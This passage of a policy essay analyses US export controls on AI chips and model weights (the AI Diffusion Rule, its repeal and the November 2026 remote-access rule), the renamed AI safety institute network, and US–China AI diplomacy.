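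BIS exempted models with published weights because it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since there would be no reason to steal a model when a better one could be downloaded. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to judge which published model was best. This gave the institute, whose testing was voluntary, a role in export controls.

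The controls on weights did not stop anyone from using a model over the internet. A company in Kenya could still pay to use the best American models, though it could not hold a copy of their weights.

### Two lists that did not match

The network and Tier 1 only partly overlapped. Seven of the nine countries that belonged to the network in their own right were in Tier 1. Kenya and Singapore were not, even though Singapore had just helped lead the network's first joint test. New Zealand, Norway and Taiwan were in Tier 1 but had no seat in the network at all.

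The EU belonged to the network as a single member, but the AI Diffusion Rule put its countries in different tiers. Ten of the 27 were in Tier 1, which excluded Austria, Greece, Poland, Portugal, the three Baltic states and ten others. The rule also left 19 of NATO's 32 members outside Tier 1, though it included Ireland, which is militarily neutral.

BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. Governments had to have measures to keep technology from being diverted, and the local business environment had to encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common security interests of the United States and its allies. The first criterion could have kept out a loyal ally with weak customs checks, since it concerns how well a country enforces export controls rather than its alignment with the United States, which the second covers. BIS did not explain its decisions country by country, so nobody outside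 the government could tell which criterion Poland had failed.

Tier 1 comes closest to a bloc of anything the administration built, because political alignment helped decide who got in and members received something valuable that others did not. But it did not correspond to "the West", and its membership differed from that of the network Washington had gathered in San Francisco because the two lists served different purposes. The network needed governments willing to work on testing, and an African member made it look more legitimate. For chips, Washington wanted places where it would be hard to smuggle them out. The administration's coalitions are better described as several overlapping groups, with the United States at the centre of each, than as one bloc.

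Tier 1 was also an unusual club. BIS had put its members on a list and could take them off. They had not applied to join or agreed to common obligations, and they had no vote on who else belonged.

### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS worried mainly about diversion and about where companies would build the largest clusters. It said Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips in countries where no licence was necessary, and that a worldwide licence requirement would let officials see who was buying chips and where they went. It worried even more about the diversion of model weights, because a thief can instantly copy them anywhere. It also feared that if companies built the largest clusters in countries with weak security or uncertain loyalties, the ability to train the most advanced models would spread there too. Finally, BIS argued that slower diffusion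 would give governments time to understand the dangers of each new generation of models before its weights spread around the world.

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it was announced. Ned Finkle, the company's head of government affairs, called it "misguided", said officials had drafted it in secret, and complained that it would cover technology found in ordinary gaming computers. The complaint about gaming computers was largely wrong, because BIS had extended an existing exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centres could go without a licence to any country outside Tier 3. The charge of secrecy had more basis. BIS issued the rule without first publishing a proposal for comment, which the law on export controls allows, but it gave companies until 15 May to comment and did not require them to comply before then.

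The European Commission objected that the rule divided EU member states. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, said that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Polish government also protested. The EU is a single market, and the rule gave a company in Munich an advantage over one in Warsaw that had nothing to do with the security of either. Defenders of the rule could reply that the seventeen countries kept several ways to get chips, and that 50,000 H100s, which would have cost well over a billion dollars, was more than most of them were likely to buy by 2027. This is a fair answer about quantity, but it does not address the unequal treatment.

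Tier 2 countries with larger ambitions had a stronger grievance. The United Arab Emirates, which Adan and colleagues count among the countries developing AI close to the frontier, was in neither the network nor Tier 1. Such countries could get more chips through approved operators, but the largest of these were likely to be American cloud companies, so foreign companies would own much of the computing power on their soil. They would also depend on Washington to renew their allowances after 2027. Defenders saw this dependence as the point of the rule, because the United States could ask for better security and distance from China in return for chips these countries badly wanted.

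The most serious objection was that the rule would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued this in February 2025 and called the rule a gift to China's AI industry, even though Microsoft could expect to become a universal operator and so be favoured over foreign rivals. Defenders answered that China had few chips to sell. Earlier controls on equipment and memory limited how many Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, could produce, and Chinese companies wanted every chip it could make.

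For 2025 the defenders had the stronger argument, since buyers could not switch to chips that did not exist. Over a longer period it is much less clear. A government that expects Washington to ration its chips has a reason to support a Chinese alternative before it is good, and customers who have built their software around Huawei's chips may not come back. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records that in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so how many buyers would have switched is unknown.

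## 2025 to December 2026: what was dropped, what came back and how the record is judged

The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but took another eighteen months to repeal it. In a press release, the Commerce Department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement. The old text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until the replacement arrived. BIS sent the White House a new rule for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

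In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act would require the agency to send it to both houses before it took effect, and Congress would then have 60 days to strike it down by a special procedure.

GAO answered on 12 May 2026 and treated the press release as two decisions. It found that the promised repeal was only the start of a process, so there was nothing yet to review. It found that the decision not to enforce was a rule that Commerce should have submitted, because it was final, applied to everyone and suspended real obligations. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's opinion did not bring the AI Diffusion Rule back into force, and GAO did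 not judge whether dropping it was wise. Companies still had to make what the law firm Pillsbury calls "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

Meanwhile BIS loosened the controls on China itself. Since January 2026 it has reviewed licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. The conditions include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States and checks on who will use the chips remotely, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change was a large departure from Biden's policy, because the H200 has about the same TPP score as the H100, more than three times the threshold BIS set in 2023. But on 31 May BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had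 left that in doubt, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy H100 chips could still rent them in Malaysia. BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, put them in data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

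Days later BIS released a new rule, which took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading customers over several sites. Centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

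At the speeds assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a service or train a small model. It could also rent from several unconnected operators, but training one large model across them would be slow and awkward.

The second main part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

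BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document, including the control on model weights. It kept an exception for shipments within the chip manufacturing chain and, more importantly, the foreign direct product rule's coverage of advanced chips going to any country, even where no licence is currently required. BIS can therefore add a sixth country to its list without first extending the rule's reach.

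| Buyer's location | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Britain | No licence for qualifying buyers | No licence |
| Poland, India | Licence for large orders, with a national cap | No licence |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Licence for large orders, with a national cap | Licence, unless the buyer is American-owned |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence for large orders, with a national cap | Licence, under the restored 2023 requirements |
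| China | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Licence, with case-by-case review for some chips such as the H200 |

*The last column leaves out the separate limit on serving Chinese customers, which applies everywhere.*

This restores a ranking of countries, but a different one. The AI Diffusion Rule had a short list of trusted countries and capped nearly everyone else. The new rule leaves most countries alone and singles out a few as likely sources of leaks. Poland no longer has grounds for complaint. Political alignment evidently did not decide which countries were singled out, since they include Thailand, a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore, which helped lead the safety institutes' first joint test.

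The November rule gives privileged access to American companies, no longer to allied countries. Under Biden's rule, a British or Japanese cloud company could have applied to become a universal operator on much the same terms as Microsoft. Now a British company building in Malaysia needs a licence for its chips, while an American competitor there does not. Judged by who gets access that others are denied, the November rule is further from a bloc than Tier 1 was. It could still develop into a harsher ranking of countries, since BIS has warned that those that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or licence requirements of their own.

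BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The Treasury, which had been the main sceptic of chip controls under Yellen, forced one through under Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

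### The safety institute and its network

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center remains part of NIST and still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

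Its foreign role changed more. Lutnick told the centre to assess rival countries' AI systems and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found were behind American ones in performance and security. Influencing foreign rules, which CSIS had seen as a possible benefit of the network, was now an explicit part of the centre's job.

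In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The United States was still a member but no longer led the network as it had in San Francisco. The new name describes fairly well what the members had managed to do together, which was mostly to compare testing methods.

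Washington was less interested in wider international forums. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed. A year later it voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI. Its diplomats had spent months in 2024 winning a UN consensus on AI, and the contrast suggests that the earlier effort depended heavily on who was president.

### A dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding

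Trump and Xi discussed AI again at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Both governments then announced a mechanism for communicating about AI-related incidents and a separate AI dialogue due in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

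The incident mechanism goes beyond anything the two sides discussed publicly in Geneva, where officials explained their views on risk. If an AI system built in one country damaged networks in the other, officials could ask whether it was an accident or an attack before deciding how to respond. They would first need to agree on what counts as an incident, who takes the calls and how fast the other side must answer. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

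The dialogue looks more like the Geneva talks, but with a broader remit that covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks, as China had wanted in 2023. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi used the Washington visit to insist that AI develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. In 2024 the Americans had wanted to talk about catastrophic risk, while most of the Chinese specialists had preferred other topics.

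It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Until it has met more than once, it is no more a channel than the 2024 Geneva meeting was. There is also no good evidence that it developed from that meeting. Asia Society and AI Safety in China both treat Geneva as its predecessor, but this shows only that Geneva came first, not that Trump's negotiators took over an agenda or a text.

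BIS released the November chip rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was to see Xi again at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed, but also asked for talks.

The leaders discussed AI despite the dispute. Afterwards Bessent described an understanding that humans would stay involved in military decisions. This is broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but weaker, because the presidents in Lima affirmed human *control*. An officer who watches a machine choose targets and could in theory object is "involved" in the decision, but might control very little of it. The Lima statement also came from both presidents, whereas Bessent gave one government's summary of a conversation.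 The two are clearly similar, but Bessent may not have had Lima in mind.

### Did the controls empty the talks?

One judgement of Biden's record is that his administration put chip controls and coalitions with allies first, which left the talks with China without substance. On this view, China wanted relief from the controls more than anything else on AI. The administration had imposed them nineteen months before the Geneva meeting and, before the delegations met, had ruled out negotiating over them. China therefore had no reason to offer anything, and the meeting produced nothing.

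The argument's facts are right, but its conclusion is weak. In Lima, China backed human control over nuclear weapons while every chip control was still in place, and in 2026 it asked for more talks in the same statement in which it threatened to retaliate. Beijing seems able to separate AI talks from chip controls when it wants to. The argument also overlooks the mistrust among specialists on both sides, who doubted that the other country would regulate its own companies. Easier access to Nvidia's chips would not have removed that doubt.

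A better version of the criticism is about what the talks could have achieved rather than whether they could happen. Governments can agree to principles that require no sacrifice while they fight over chips. But it is hard to see China accepting an agreement to limit what either side builds when the US government was openly trying to stay as far ahead as it could.

### Did diplomacy make the competition safer?

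Chivvis and Hsia's March 2026 Carnegie study is more favorable, concluding that diplomacy made the competition safer. If the rivalry had no end in sight, as the officials believed, each government needed to know how the other would interpret its moves. On this reading, regular meetings served that purpose even when they settled nothing, so Geneva's lack of results is not a great embarrassment.

US–China relations became calmer after 2023, and the Sullivan–Wang meetings are a plausible reason. But the study's main witnesses worked for the administration it assesses. They know best what they were trying to do, but they also have an interest in believing that it worked. Nobody can observe whether a crisis would have happened without the diplomacy. China also had its own reasons to want calm, which former US officials are poorly placed to weigh.

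The study's argument is weak for AI. The channel that worked covered the whole relationship, and the one meant for AI met only once. If regular contact was the point, "diplomacy made competition safer" does not explain why the two governments held no second round in the eight months after Geneva. The study is more persuasive about crises like those over Taiwan, where two militaries might misread each other within hours, than about AI, whose dangers the two governments had barely begun to define together.

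### Should the controls have been tighter?

The third position is that talking to Beijing gained little and that the administration should have spent the effort on stricter controls. Matt Pottinger, a senior China adviser in Trump's first White House, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, argued in 2024 that the United States should try to win the contest with China rather than manage it. Many in Congress also think the controls have gaps. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to bring remote access under export controls.

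Events have largely proved these critics right about the leaks. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's modified chips until October 2023 and rented better ones abroad until November 2026.

The critics have a weaker case against the talks. The talks would have done harm only if they had held back the controls, and there is little sign of that under Biden. Disagreements between departments delayed the first rules and the 2023 revision, and BIS tightened the controls again within weeks of the Lima meeting. The best evidence for the critics' fear comes from the next administration. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

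The other difficulty is getting allies to cooperate. Senators are considering a bill to compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. It may succeed, but both governments resisted the milder demands of 2023, and policymakers who assume they will accept harsher ones need to explain what Washington would do if they refused.

### Views from China

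The Chinese government's account is close to the first judgement but puts more stress on unfairness. Beijing says the United States restricts a developing country's technology, gets its allies to do the same and then proposes to discuss safety. It has responded partly with institutions of its own. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, open to countries that Washington's groups had left out.

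Views in Beijing differ on whether the talks are a sham. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the working-level contacts agreed in September 2026 suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". His argument is close to Carnegie's.

China's official complaint about export controls carries less weight because China uses them too. It put its own controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and much electronic equipment, in response to American tariffs in 2025. At the September summit, the White House was still trying to get shipments back to what it considered appropriate levels.
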